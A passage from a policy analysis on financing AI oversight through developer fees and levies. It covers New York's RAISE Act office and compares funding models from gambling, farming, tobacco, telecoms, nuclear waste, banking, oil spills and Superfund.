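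AI developers are not among the groups in that law, and the RAISE Act gives them no licence that the department could suspend. If a developer fails to pay on time, the office may hold a hearing and then charge "an amount equal to the assessments owed". That could mean a penalty on top of the debt, which would double the bill, or only the debt itself. If it means only the debt, a company could gain by delaying, although it would be breaking the ban on operating without payment. The $1,000 daily penalty applies to missing or false disclosures, and fines of up to $3 million apply to other violations.

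The cost of the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) is still uncertain. The office announced its first full-time appointment in September 2026, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк усиливает контроль за ИИ* reports that the state budget includes $10.4 million for staff and computer systems to carry out the act, but this figure is second-hand and may change. If it is right, it equals about 0.01 percent of the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at their third-quarter rate.

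The legislature can authorise spending that a fee later repays, so a line in the state budget doesn't mean that taxpayers will bear the cost. The New York State Department of Financial Services says it is funded entirely by the companies it regulates and receives nothing from the state's general fund. Its older assessment law also makes insurers, banks and virtual-currency firms pay any operating expenses that the other charges don't cover. Under that wording, these firms could end up paying some of DIGIT's start-up costs, because the office began work before any developer owed a fee.

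Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the registration portal opened on 10 November 2026. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide, reminded developers about assessment payments late that month but gave no amount or formula. New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* describes the office as "funded by fees on developers themselves", which correctly identifies who pays but makes the arrangement sound more settled than it is.

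The fee covers only part of what shared safety infrastructure needs. It will pay for DIGIT to collect and review incident reports, enforce registration and publish a yearly report from 2028, but the act does not require DIGIT to test models. Donors and other funders will pay for a new centre at Binghamton University, which will run independent tests of advanced systems and help DIGIT review developers' safety plans. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the centre has $55 million in donations and capital.

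A proposed RAISE Act 2.0 could change that division. It would give regulators more power to examine how companies develop their models and would require audits by state-licensed assessors, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). If the legislature added those duties to the same part of the law, the existing fee would cover the office's extra costs without a new vote on funding.

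### The missing fee in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has no equivalent of the platform fee. The Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models, but it can't charge them for the AI Office's work, and the fines are not reserved for the office. Under the act, companies do pay the private bodies that certify some high-risk systems, and member states may have to pay for advice from the Commission's panel of scientific experts.

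The Commission's November 2025 draft of the Digital Omnibus came closest to an official proposal. For certain high-risk AI systems that the AI Office supervises, the Commission would carry out the checks the act requires before sale, and the provider requesting a check would pay for it. Such a fee resembles the charge for a drug application. It would not fund monitoring of general-purpose models or accident investigations, because no company applies for either.

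EU legislators would have to amend the AI Act before the Commission could extend the platform fee to AI developers. The General Court's ruling suggests that the amended act, or a delegated act under it, would need to set out the method for dividing the cost. The platform formula would also work badly for AI. A limit based on profit would exempt loss-making developers, and user numbers are a poor measure because nobody can count the users of an open-weight model that people run on their own machines. A fee based on revenue, with a minimum payment, would avoid both problems.

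### Terms for an AI oversight fee

| Fee | Who decides the total | How companies divide it | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug reviews | Congress, through a base and adjustments in law | Per application and per product | $1.5 billion base, fiscal 2027 |
| EU platforms | European Commission, from its estimated costs | Monthly users, limited by profit | About €45 million for 2023 |
| US audit regulator | The board, with the SEC's approval | Mostly by market value | $306 million in 2026 |
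| New York's AI office | Department of Financial Services, within the state budget | "Pro rata", on a basis still to be set | $10.4 million, as Finance.ua reports |

Companies accept a fee more easily when they can check the calculation and someone other than the regulator has approved the spending. The drug and audit fees have both features and have lasted for more than 20 years. The platform fee had a clear formula, but the Commission used the wrong legal form for one of its inputs. New York clearly requires companies to pay but doesn't have a formula yet.

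Review deadlines need more care in AI than they did in medicine. Patients can die waiting for a drug to be approved, which justified accepting some risk for speed. Delaying a model release mostly costs the developer money, although some users would also go without a useful tool. The sums are still large enough to create heavy pressure. If a delay cost Anthropic 1 percent of its third-quarter revenue, it would lose $170 million, about 16 times the reported budget for New York's office. A developer would gladly pay a higher fee for a guaranteed quick decision, and an underfunded regulator might agree.

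New York has avoided this so far because DIGIT doesn't approve models and has no release dates to meet. If a later law required an evaluation before release, developers could reasonably ask how long it would take. The regulator could publish a target time and report how often it met the target, but keep the right to extend a review when testers found something they couldn't explain. The law should also let the regulator spend fee income on overseeing models after release. The FDA could not spend its drug fees on monitoring drugs already on the market for the first ten years of its fee program.

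The number of payers also affects the regulator's independence. Thousands of companies support the audit regulator, so none of them matters much to its budget. Only a handful of developers are likely to meet New York's thresholds, and one of them could owe a third or more of the office's costs. If that company disputed its bill, the office might have to cut staff while it waited for a decision. Collecting payment in advance, as New York already does from insurers, would reduce this risk, and so would requiring companies to pay a bill before disputing it.

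This kind of fee also limits what the regulator can fund. New York may charge developers only for administering the act, so it could bill them for the time its staff spend reading incident reports, but probably not for a five-year research programme on preventing incidents.

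## Levies that pay for research and common services

A levy can pay for long-term research if the law ties the money to a purpose instead of to a regulator's costs. British gambling companies pay for addiction research and treatment, and Australian farmers pay for crop and livestock research. California's cigarette taxes support studies of the diseases that smoking causes. American phone companies pay into a fund that helps connect remote homes, schools and clinics.

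### Britain's gambling levy

For about 20 years, Britain relied on donations from gambling companies. A charity founded in 2002, later called GambleAware, collected most of the money. The Gambling Commission, which regulates the industry, required every licensed operator to give something each year but had no power to set the amount. Parliament gave ministers the power to impose a levy in 2005, but no government had used it, according to the UK government's *Consultation on the structure, distribution and governance of the statutory levy* (2023). Some companies gave almost nothing, including one that donated £7 in a quarter and a bookmaker that gave £10, according to SBC News' *GambleAware publishes first RET contributions ahead of statutory levy change* (2024).

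The biggest gambling companies gave large sums only after a minister pressed them. In July 2019, five of them promised to raise their contributions over four years from 0.1 percent of gross gambling yield (stakes minus winnings) to 1 percent. They later promised GambleAware £100 million for treatment by 2024. Voluntary funding rose from about £10 million in 2019 to about £50 million in 2023.

The companies seem to have kept their promise. According to PoliticsHome, their trade body claims that they gave £22.5 million more than the promised £100 million. But few others joined in. The four largest operators gave £46.6 million of the £49.5 million that GambleAware received in 2023–24, and all other donors together gave £2.9 million.

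The main problem was that some intended recipients refused the money. NHS England, which ran the health service there, stopped accepting GambleAware's funding in April 2022 because the industry gave it voluntarily. A minister told Parliament that some researchers had refused it too (Parallel Parliament, *Statutory Levy on Gambling Operators*, 2023). The Charity Commission looked into a complaint about GambleAware in 2024 and found no evidence that the industry had influenced the charity's decisions, according to GambleAware's own closing report (2026). By then, suspicion of industry influence had split the charity's services from the health service's clinics.

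The gambling industry offered to extend the 1 percent rate to more online companies. The government chose a compulsory levy anyway, mainly to settle doubts about independence. Donations fell after the pledge ran out. GambleAware received £4.6 million between July and September 2024, about a quarter less than a year earlier, although companies may have given less because they expected a levy (GambleAware, 2024).

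The levy began in April 2025. The UK government's *Statutory gambling levy* lists these rates, most of them charged on the previous year's gross gambling yield:

| Type of operator | Rate |
|---|---|
| Most online operators, software suppliers | 1.1% |
| Casinos, betting shops | 0.5% |
| Racecourse bookmakers, adult arcades, bingo halls | 0.2% |
| Family arcades, pool betting, machine suppliers | 0.1% |
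| Charity and local lotteries, on what they keep after prizes and good causes | 0.1% |

The government charges online gambling companies more than betting shops and casinos because it links some online products to higher rates of problem gambling, and because physical venues cost more to run. New Zealand also considers how many people seek treatment for each kind of gambling when it sets its levy. An AI levy that similarly counted reported accidents would penalise developers that report honestly.

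British ministers first planned to exempt gambling companies with a yield below £500,000 from the levy, but then exempted only those with bills of £10 or less. A betting shop with a yield of £400,000 therefore owes £2,000 instead of nothing. Racing Post's *Independent bookmakers face 'hammer blow' from new statutory levy on gambling operators* reports that small bookmakers had asked for a lower rate. Operators that don't pay can lose their licence, according to Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 12th February 2025* (2025).

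The levy raised just under £120 million in its first year, more than the £90 million to £100 million officials had expected. They had increased the rates slightly because their first version would have raised only about £84 million. Half the money is for treatment, 30 percent for prevention and 20 percent for research. The UK government's *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* (2024) notes that the regulations that created the levy don't mention this split. Ministers could presumably change the split without amending the regulations.

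Separate public bodies commission each kind of work. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of British science, leads on research. Its share and the Gambling Commission's together came to £22.1 million for 2025–26, according to Innovate UK's *UK's largest independent gambling harms research centre launches*. The money has paid for 32 rapid evidence reviews, 19 research partnerships and a new centre run by four universities.

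The move was harder for charities that help gamblers directly. GambleAware closed in March 2026, and the new grants were due to start in April. Civil Society's *Short-term fund ‘rapidly’ set up after gambling levy raises £120m* (2026) reports that the government hurriedly created a three-month fund because late decisions might have left vulnerable people without help. Charities could apply only if they had used industry money before and had failed to win a new grant. SBC News' *GamCare banks £16m buffer to protect frontline services under levy transition* (2026) reports that GamCare, the largest treatment charity, had £16 million in reserve. Smaller groups had less in reserve, and Focus Gaming News' *Grants launched to help UK charities affected by shift* (2026) reports that a network of people harmed by gambling complained that some might have to close.

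*The politics of the Gambling Levy money* (LabourList, 2026), an opinion article, argues that officials rejected newer, independent charities while approving older ones that had built up reserves from industry donations. It gives no figures, but the pattern is plausible because financial checks favour applicants with reserves. The prevention fund has since added seven recipients, on 6 November, bringing the total in England to 40 (Tupikova, *OHID Adds Gambling with Lives and Gamban to Levy Prevention Fund*, 2026).

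Treatment has a further problem because the government is abolishing NHS England. SBC News (2026) reported in May that NHS England, a month after taking over treatment, had not yet said how it would spend its share of the levy.

A government that replaced donations to AI testers with a levy could cause a similar funding gap. A tester who went three months without a grant could easily take a job at a developer, so grants from the levy should start before the donations stop.

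### Farm research in Australia

Australian farmers pay levies on what they produce or sell, usually at a rate specific to each crop or animal. Grain growers pay 0.99 percent of the sale value for research. The agriculture department collects the money and passes it to 15 research and development corporations, which choose projects and hire universities, state agencies and companies to do them.

The government generally pays half of a corporation's eligible research spending, up to a limit, according to the Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry's *Research and development corporations*. The limit is usually 0.5 percent of the value of the industry's output, so for an industry that produces A$10 billion a year, the government will pay at most A$50 million. If farmers contribute A$40 million, the government can match all of it, and the corporation has A$80 million to spend. If they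 contribute A$90 million, the government still pays only A$50 million. The corporations together manage about A$800 million a year, according to *Empowering Rural Industries*, published by their joint body, Rural RDCs.

Farmers have a lot of control over the levies. Each industry decides how to divide its levy between research, marketing and protection against pests and disease, according to AgriFutures Australia's *About your levy*. Wool growers vote on their rate every three years, and those who have paid more get more votes. In 2018 they cut it from 2 percent to 1.5 percent.

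The government owns five of the corporations, and the agriculture minister appoints most of their directors from candidates a selection panel nominates for their expertise. The other ten are companies owned by their industries, and levy payers generally elect their directors. Australia's *Primary Industries and Energy Research and Development Act 1989* barred executives of the farmers' representative organisations from the research councils it set up.

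Letting payers vote on a levy suits farm research because the farmers who pay also get much of the benefit, and few of them could run a plant-breeding laboratory alone. With AI safety research, the developers who pay would get less of the benefit, and more of them could do the research alone. In the earlier five-developer example, companies that counted only their own gains chose a budget less than half the right size. If votes were also weighted by payment, two or three companies could set the rate for everyone.

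Estimates of the benefit are high. growAG's *Australian research and development corporations* claims that each dollar spent on farm research returns almost A$8 to farmers over ten years. Yorke Peninsula Country Times' *R&D delivers eightfold return* reports that a training programme for shearers and wool handlers returned A$6.05 per dollar. The programme's net benefit of A$14.7 million implies that it cost about A$2.9 million.

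The corporations have a strong interest in reporting high estimated returns, because farmers can vote to pay less and the government can stop matching. The estimates also depend on which projects they choose to evaluate. One early evaluation started with 36 projects selected because they had been highly successful, then added 32 drawn at random from about 600. The random sample gives a much fairer average, but evaluators must still guess how much farmers would have improved without the research. An average return also can't show whether the budget should grow, since the next project may be worth far less than the earlier ones.

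The Productivity Commission, which advises the Australian government on economic policy, reviewed the system in 2011. Its report, *Rural Research and Development Corporations*, recommended more open evaluation and moving some public money from research that benefits a single industry to broader research. The Commission judged that the public was paying too much for work that directly benefited farmers and proposed halving the limit on matching payments, but the government refused.

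Matching would be a simple way to cover the public's share of an AI fund and would give the legislature a reason to keep contributing. But the Australian review suggests that public money should go first to work that developers have little reason to fund themselves, such as investigating accidents or preparing for the failure of a large AI service.

### Tobacco taxes in California

In 1988, California voters passed Proposition 99, which added 25 cents to the tax on a pack of cigarettes and reserved 5 percent of the revenue for research. Tobacco companies did not want this research because it might further reduce their sales. Distributors pay the tax and largely pass it on to smokers. The added tax raised more than $500 million a year at first, so the share reserved for research was more than $25 million a year.

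The University of California distributes the research money through its Tobacco-Related Disease Research Program. Scientists from outside the state judge the applications, and tobacco companies have no part in the decision. Proposition 56, which passed in 2016, raised the tax by another $2 a pack, extended it to e-cigarettes containing nicotine and gave the programme a share of the new revenue.

Before this, much research on smoking had depended on the tobacco companies' goodwill. In 1954 they founded the body that became the Council for Tobacco Research, which spent hundreds of millions of dollars over four decades and helped them argue that the science was unsettled. In a 1998 paper in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero compared 106 review articles on passive smoking. They found that 94 percent of the reviews by authors with links to the industry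 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13 percent of the others. The companies may have sought out scientists who already held this view, but their money still helped spread it.

Although the companies had been kept away from the grants, politicians still diverted the fund's money. In the mid-1990s, California's governor and legislature moved money from the health education and research accounts to medical care. Health groups sued, and a state appeals court ruled in 1996 that the transfers violated Proposition 99. The court had clear grounds to stop them because voters had limited the legislature's power to amend the measure.

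Income from Proposition 99 fell by about half over 25 years as people smoked less. The decline in smoking was good for public health, but it reduced research funding while the research was still needed, because lung cancer can appear decades after a person starts smoking. An AI fund would have a similar problem if its levy fell on a dangerous activity that other rules were trying to stop.

The tax and the programmes it paid for reduced smoking. In 2010, Alberto Abadie, Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller estimated the effect by comparing California with a combination of other states that matched it before 1988. By 2000, Californians were buying about 26 fewer packs per person each year than the comparison predicted. But the method can't separate the effect of the higher price from that of the advertising campaign, and it provides almost no evidence about the value of the research grants.

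### The Universal Service Fund

American phone companies have long subsidised service in places where it would otherwise cost too much. Congress put the arrangement into law in 1996, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) runs it through the Universal Service Fund. The fund spends about $8 billion a year on rural networks, discounts for poor households, and connections for schools, libraries and rural clinics. A nonprofit company, the Universal Service Administrative Company, handles the money under the FCC's rules. Its board includes representatives of the phone companies, some of which receive large subsidies.

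Every three months the FCC estimates what the fund's programmes will cost and sets a rate on phone companies' revenue from interstate and international services to cover that cost. Most companies add the charge to their customers' bills. The rate was just under 6 percent in early 2000 and 38.1 percent in the last quarter of 2025, when a customer with $10 of service subject to the charge would have paid another $3.81.

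The levy rate rose partly because spending grew and partly because taxable revenue fell by more than half as people replaced long-distance calls with internet services, which the levy mostly doesn't cover. If costs double while the base shrinks by 60 percent, the rate rises fivefold. The fund now helps pay for broadband, but broadband revenue isn't levied. The FCC and Congress have discussed widening the base for years, but any change would give the new payers a reason to object.

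Consumers' Research, a conservative advocacy group, argued that Congress had unlawfully handed its power to tax to the FCC, and that the FCC had handed part of it to a private company. A federal appeals court agreed in 2024. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 6–3 in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* on 27 June 2025.

Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that Congress need not state a maximum rate or sum. The law required the FCC to raise an amount "sufficient" for the programmes, which bars it from raising much more or much less. The law also described the services and people the fund could support. The private administrator's role was lawful because it only made calculations and proposals, while the FCC kept the final decision. Justice Neil Gorsuch argued in dissent that Congress had left the size of a tax to an agency.

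Under this ruling, Congress could let an agency set the rate of an AI levy each year without a fixed cap. The law would need to define fairly closely what work the levy funds and who benefits. A fund described only as being for "AI safety" would be much easier to challenge than one for testing frontier models, investigating accidents and publishing the results.

### How far the evidence applies to AI safety research

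| Levy | Raised more than pledges? | Payers' influence on the work | Lasting income? | Measured benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British gambling | Yes, more than twice as much | No formal role in choosing grants | Too early to know | Not yet |
| Australian farming | No comparable pledge | Strong, by design | Yes, for more than 35 years | High, but mostly self-reported |
| Californian tobacco | No comparable pledge | None over grants | Shrank until voters added a new tax | Less smoking, but research not separated |
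| US phone service | No comparable pledge | Seats on the administrator's board | Yes, through much higher rates | Mixed |

Only the gambling levy allows a direct comparison between compulsory payments and pledges. In its first year it raised more than twice the £53 million that operators had given in 2022–23, partly because it also charged companies that had given very little. The same would probably happen in AI, where a few developers started the AI Safety Fund and nobody else has to contribute. But the gambling operators' 2019 pledge had already increased donations fivefold without a new law. A government could ask AI developers for a similar pledge while it drafted a levy, and the prospect of a levy might lead them to give more.

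The NHS's refusal may be the more useful lesson, because METR might also turn down grants from a larger voluntary fund, given its policy on developers' money. A levy could avoid this problem if a public research body chose the projects, as UK Research and Innovation does for gambling research.

A grant-making body in which industry has no vote would protect AI research less well than it protected tobacco research. Scientists can study smokers without a cigarette company's permission, but many AI safety experiments need access to unreleased models or training records. A developer with no vote on the grants could still steer the research by deciding what to share. A levy would therefore need to come with a legal right for researchers to access these models and records.

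The American phone fund is the clearest warning about income. Congress defined its base around the services of the 1990s, and within two decades people were communicating in other ways. AI changes faster, so a base limited to chatbot subscriptions or tokens might become outdated within a few years. British gambling revenue is still growing, with Dawson (2026) reporting a rise of 4.4 percent in a year in *Britain’s gambling market grows to £17.46 billion in FY2026*. One year's growth doesn't show that the levy will last, but a broad base that includes new online products should help.

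Good evidence of benefit is scarce even for the older levies. The British government says it can't yet estimate precisely how much a project will reduce harm, and plans a first formal review by 2030. The phone fund has distributed money since the 1990s, but in 2017 the Government Accountability Office could not confirm that 1.2 million of the 3.5 million people it checked were eligible for their discounts.

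Austan Goolsbee and Jonathan Guryan found in 2006 that the phone fund's subsidies had increased the number of Californian classrooms with internet access by about two-thirds, but had little effect on test scores. An AI safety fund could make the same mistake if it counted published evaluations without checking whether developers fixed the reported faults.

Serious AI accidents have also been too rare so far for a fund to measure its effect on them, as California could with cigarette sales. The fund could instead record how many faults its testers found before release, how many of those faults developers repaired, and how often other laboratories used its methods. If it received more good proposals than it could fund, it could choose by lottery among those that reviewers ranked equally. Comparing the winners with the losers a few years later would show what the grants had added, which the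 Australian estimates can't show.

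## Funds built up for harm that comes later

Research and testing cost money every year, but the costs of an accident or dangerous waste may come decades after the work that caused them. By then the company responsible may have closed. Governments have charged nuclear power companies, banks, oil importers and chemical makers for such costs, sometimes in advance and sometimes only after the damage.

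### America's nuclear waste money

From 1983, American power companies paid the federal government a tenth of a cent for each kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity. A household that used 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year, all from reactors, contributed $10 through its bills. In return, as the Center on Global Energy Policy (2026) explains, the government promised to start taking used reactor fuel away for disposal by 1998, but it still hasn't started. About 99,000 tonnes had piled up by May 2026, mostly at the power stations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026).

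The US Nuclear Waste Fund held $51.4 billion at the end of September 2025, according to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary*. Power companies had paid in $21.8 billion since 1983, and interest and other gains had added $37.3 billion. The government had spent $11.5 billion, most of it on a planned underground repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. In fiscal 2025 the fund earned $1.9 billion, while the whole waste programme spent $22 million.

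Budget rules explain part of the failure. The Blue Ribbon Commission on America's Nuclear Future, which the Obama administration set up to find a new policy, explained that the fees reduced the federal deficit on paper, while spending from the fund counted towards the yearly limits on ordinary programmes. Spending more on the repository therefore meant spending less on something else, even though the power companies had already paid for the repository. GAO found that Congress often gave the programme less than the department requested, and that the request and the final sum differed by an average of $90 million a year.

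More money might not have been enough. In 1987 Congress made Yucca Mountain the only disposal site the Energy Department could consider, and Nevada fought the plan for decades. The Obama administration halted it in 2010. In three budgets, the first Trump administration requested money to revive it, and Congress refused each time. The law still names Yucca Mountain. Energy Secretary Chris Wright told Congress in April 2026 that the law would probably need attention, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOE’s Wright Says He’ll Work With Congress on Nuclear Waste Law* (2026). In July the department shortlisted five other states for nuclear campuses that could include a disposal site.

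After the project stopped, power companies and state regulators sued to end the fee, which was bringing in about $750 million a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Civilian Nuclear Waste Disposal* (2021). The law required the energy secretary to check each year whether the fee was too high or too low. Without a site whose cost it could estimate, the department could say only that the fund might end up anywhere from $2 trillion short to $4.9 trillion over. Silberman (2013) wrote for a federal appeals court in *National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. United States Department of Energy* that this range was "absolutely useless". The court ordered the department to ask Congress to set the fee at zero, and collection stopped on 16 May 2014. It can resume if the government produces a plan whose cost it can estimate.

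A law that required a yearly estimate of future AI damage would invite the same lawsuit. Legislators could avoid that lawsuit by setting a target sum in the law and reviewing the sum every few years.

American taxpayers now pay for the delay. Power companies have sued the government for the cost of storing fuel it should have collected, and a court ruled in 2002 that the compensation could not come from the waste fund. The Treasury had paid the companies $8.6 billion by the end of fiscal 2020. The American Nuclear Society's *U.S. spent fuel liability jumps to $44.5 billion* reports a much larger estimate of the government's liability.

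Sweden's reactor owners pay into a fund outside the government's budget. The government sets a separate fee for each owner, normally every three years, using new estimates of disposal costs. Owners must also provide guarantees that the state can call on if a reactor closes before its owner has paid enough. The nuclear companies jointly own SKB, the firm that carries out the disposal. The government approved SKB's repository at Forsmark in 2022, and construction began in January 2025. Finland also keeps its fund outside the state budget and has already dug a repository at Olkiluoto.

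The Blue Ribbon Commission on America's Nuclear Future cited a 2005 comparison of 11 countries, in which the United States was the only one whose legislature controlled annual spending from nuclear waste fees. But Sweden and Finland also had communities willing to host disposal sites. GAO lists voluntary participation and informed consent among the features of site selection in both countries, and no funding rule could have secured either in Nevada.

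### Europe's fund for failing banks

The Single Resolution Fund helps authorities in the euro area sell, restructure or wind down failing banks. The EU created it after the 2008 financial crisis, in which taxpayers rescued many banks. Banks had eight years to build it up to its target of at least 1 percent of the deposits that national schemes insure. The fund held about €78 billion at the end of 2023, and the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that runs it, collected no regular contributions for the next two years.

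A bank's contribution depends on its size and its risk. Let L be its liabilities, leaving out its own capital and its insured deposits, and let w be a risk weight between 0.8 and 1.5. Apart from small banks, which pay fixed sums, the calculation is roughly:

Bank i's contribution = yearly target × (Lᵢ × wᵢ) ÷ (L₁ × w₁ + … + Lₙ × wₙ)

If two banks had the same L and had to raise €23 million between them, the safest possible bank would pay €8 million and the riskiest €15 million. The weights are based on figures that supervisors already collect, such as a bank's capital and its sources of funding. They also depend on how each bank compares with its competitors, whose figures are confidential. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that the Board could keep those figures secret but had not explained its calculation well enough. AI developers would probably raise the same complaint about any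 charge that depended on secret test results from rival models.

The fund can normally contribute only after shareholders and creditors have absorbed losses equal to at least 8 percent of the bank's total liabilities and capital. Its contribution is then usually limited to 5 percent of the same total. When Banco Popular failed in 2017, its shareholders and junior creditors took the losses and Santander bought it for €1, so the fund paid nothing.

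A single large bank failure could still exhaust the fund. Five percent of €2 trillion is €100 billion, more than the fund holds. The Board can then borrow or demand extra contributions from the surviving banks, up to three times the regular yearly amount. It can let a bank pay later if paying immediately would endanger that bank. The EU also planned a line of credit from the European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's rescue fund, but Italy's parliament voted in December 2023 against the treaty change this required.

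An AI fund could copy the target and the power to collect more. It would be much harder to find an equivalent of insured deposits, which give the Board a rough measure of the money at stake.

### Oil spills

The international oil-spill funds collect most of their money after an accident. The shipowner pays first, even if it did nothing wrong, and must carry insurance if the ship transports more than 2,000 tonnes of oil. If the claims exceed the owner's liability limit, the rest comes from companies that received more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a member country in a year.

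The treaties set the limits in special drawing rights (SDR), a unit based on several currencies and worth roughly $1.40.

| Layer | Who pays | Total available for one spill, including earlier layers |
|---|---|---|
| Shipowner | The owner's insurer | 4.5 million to 89.8 million SDR, depending on the ship's size |
| 1992 Fund | Oil receivers in member countries | 203 million SDR |
| Supplementary Fund | Oil receivers in countries that joined it | 750 million SDR |

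Suppose a spill requires £30 million from receivers that together took in 1.5 billion tonnes of oil. A refinery that received 10 million tonnes would owe £200,000. If a receiver is bankrupt, the fund can give up collecting from it, and the others make up the difference. This works because there are many payers, spread across more than 100 countries. But if one of five frontier developers disappeared, the other four might each have to pay a quarter more.

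The limits have left some victims only partly compensated. When the tanker *Prestige* broke up off Spain in 2002, about €171.5 million was available under the treaties. Spanish courts later put the damage at well over €1 billion, and claimants had to share the available money in proportion to their losses. Governments created the Supplementary Fund in 2003, but membership is optional and the fund doesn't cover earlier spills.

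Charging oil receivers also means that a company may pay for pollution from a ship it neither owned nor hired. The treaties justify this by treating pollution as a cost of moving oil. In AI, the equivalent payers would be the large businesses that use the models, and they would have even less influence over how safely developers train them than a refinery has over which ship carries its oil.

### Superfund after its taxes lapsed

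The American Superfund programme cleans up land contaminated with hazardous waste. Congress created it in 1980, after residents of Love Canal in New York State learned that their neighbourhood stood beside and partly on a chemical dump. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tries to make the companies responsible for a site pay for the work. If they no longer exist or can't pay, the EPA can use the programme's fund. Much of the fund's money came from taxes on oil and chemicals and, from 1987, a tax on large companies' income.

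All three taxes expired at the end of 1995. The programme relied on its savings until 2003 and then mainly on general taxation. Its yearly funding, adjusted for inflation, fell from about $2 billion in 1999 to $1.1 billion in 2013, and the number of sites where construction finished fell from 85 to 14. The remaining sites were often larger and harder to clean, which explains some of the decline. The EPA also lacked money, so it postponed work at sites that were ready to start.

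Congress restored the chemical taxes in July 2022, at twice their old rates, and the oil tax in January 2023, at 16.4 cents a barrel. The chemical taxes are due to expire again at the end of 2031. For fiscal 2024, Congress cut the programme's ordinary funding from about $1.3 billion to $540 million because it expected the restored taxes to cover the gap.

The 26 years without a chemical tax complicate the case for giving an AI levy an end date. If a levy for testing lapsed, Congress could find other money or close the programme, but if a levy pays for damage that has already happened, the obligation remains when the income stops. The law could let the rate expire for new activity while keeping a smaller charge until the fund had paid its existing claims.

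### One loss and two payers

Suppose two equally large developers, Alder and Birch, are jointly responsible for compensating victims of AI accidents. One of Alder's models causes a $100 million loss, and Alder goes bankrupt with no assets left. How much the victims receive depends on when the two companies had to pay.

| Arrangement | Alder pays | Birch pays | Victims receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each paid $5 million a year for ten years before the loss | $50 million | $50 million | $100 million |
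| Each had paid for only three years, with no power to collect more | $15 million | $15 million | $30 million |
| Each had paid for three years, and Birch must cover the gap | $15 million | $85 million | $100 million |
| Payment after the loss, each liable for half | $0 | $50 million | $50 million |
| Payment after the loss, Birch liable for the whole | $0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| Payment after the loss, with a bank guarantee for each half | Alder's bank pays $50 million | $50 million | $100 million |

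Collecting in advance protects both the victims and Birch from Alder's bankruptcy, but only if the fund has had time to grow. It also takes money that the companies could have invested. The table ignores interest, but a dollar that earns 3 percent a year in a fund becomes $1.34 after ten years, while Birch would have $2.59 if it could earn 10 percent a year by investing that dollar in its business. If the accident never happens, managers must keep a large sum safe for decades from politicians who want to use it for something else.

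Collecting money from developers only after an accident avoids leaving funds idle and lets the total charged match the damage. But developers may be least able to pay then, because an accident serious enough to bankrupt one of them could also frighten its rivals' customers and investors. OpenAI's operating losses already exceed its revenue, so it might not be able to meet a sudden demand for billions of dollars.

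Guarantees, like the ones Swedish reactor owners provide, are a reasonable compromise for AI. Alder would pay its bank a yearly fee and keep the rest of its money, and the bank would have a reason to examine Alder's safety practices before accepting the risk. But banks would refuse to guarantee very large sums and would charge a risky start-up far more than an established company. A law could therefore combine a modest advance fund with guarantees for the next layer of costs and a limited power to collect more.

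### Making developers liable for each other

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that frontier developers cover damages that exceed what the responsible company can pay. The proposal relies almost entirely on payment after a loss.

A company can't lose more than it has. If a developer worth $50 billion causes $200 billion in damage, it loses $50 billion and the victims bear the rest. The developer therefore has no financial reason to prevent the last $150 billion of damage. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof". Friedman adds in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* that competition makes this worse, since a developer that moves staff and computing power to safety work may fall behind rivals that don't.

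He takes his model from American insurance. When an insurer fails, a guaranty association in each state pays many of its customers' claims, often up to $300,000 each, and charges the state's other insurers. Under Friedman's version, a court would first have to find a developer liable. The developer would normally pay until it had nothing left, and the others would then divide the remainder according to how risky each one was. If w is a company's risk weight, its share would be:

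Company i's share = unpaid damages × wᵢ ÷ total weight of the other developers

Suppose an accident causes $100 billion of damage and the responsible company can pay only $40 billion. Three other developers, with weights of 3, 2 and 1, would split the remaining $60 billion in proportion to their weights, owing $30 billion, $20 billion and $10 billion. If the developer with a weight of 3 had reduced it to 2 before the accident, it would owe $24 billion, and the other two would owe $6 billion more between them. Each developer would therefore have a reason to become safer and to dispute its rivals' weights.

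Developers would also have a reason to watch each other. If the company in the example had a 1 percent chance each year of causing the accident, the expected yearly cost to the other three would be $600 million. Inspections that reduced the chance to 0.8 percent would save them $120 million. But the free-riding problem would return. If the inspections cost $80 million, the three would gain $40 million by paying together, yet none would pay for them alone, because even the largest would receive only half of the saving, or $60 million.

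Friedman expects developers to cooperate through safety agreements, outside audits or a jointly owned insurer of the kind large American law firms have formed to cover claims from clients. The insurer could refuse cover to developers that failed to meet basic safety standards and charge less to those that took extra precautions. Developers know far more about frontier models than most regulators do, so their inspections could find problems that a government office would miss.

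Such cooperation could easily become collusion. Developers that met to agree on safe release dates could also agree to delay products or keep prices high, and a joint insurer could set conditions that new competitors couldn't meet. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive a challenge under antitrust law, which bans deals that restrict competition, but he would write an exemption into the statute to remove doubt. A broad exemption would take away one of the few checks on the group. It would be safer for a levy-funded public body to carry out the inspections and tell the other developers only what they need to know about their exposure.

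Careful companies could also pay for careless ones. Friedman suggests estimating risk from computing power, the number of parameters in a model and AI revenue. These largely measure size, so a developer that doubled its safety staff would owe the same share as before, and a large, careful company would owe more than a small, reckless one. American bank regulators can adjust deposit-insurance charges using capital ratios and inspection ratings refined over decades. AI regulators have nothing as reliable, though published tests could gradually supply some of the evidence.

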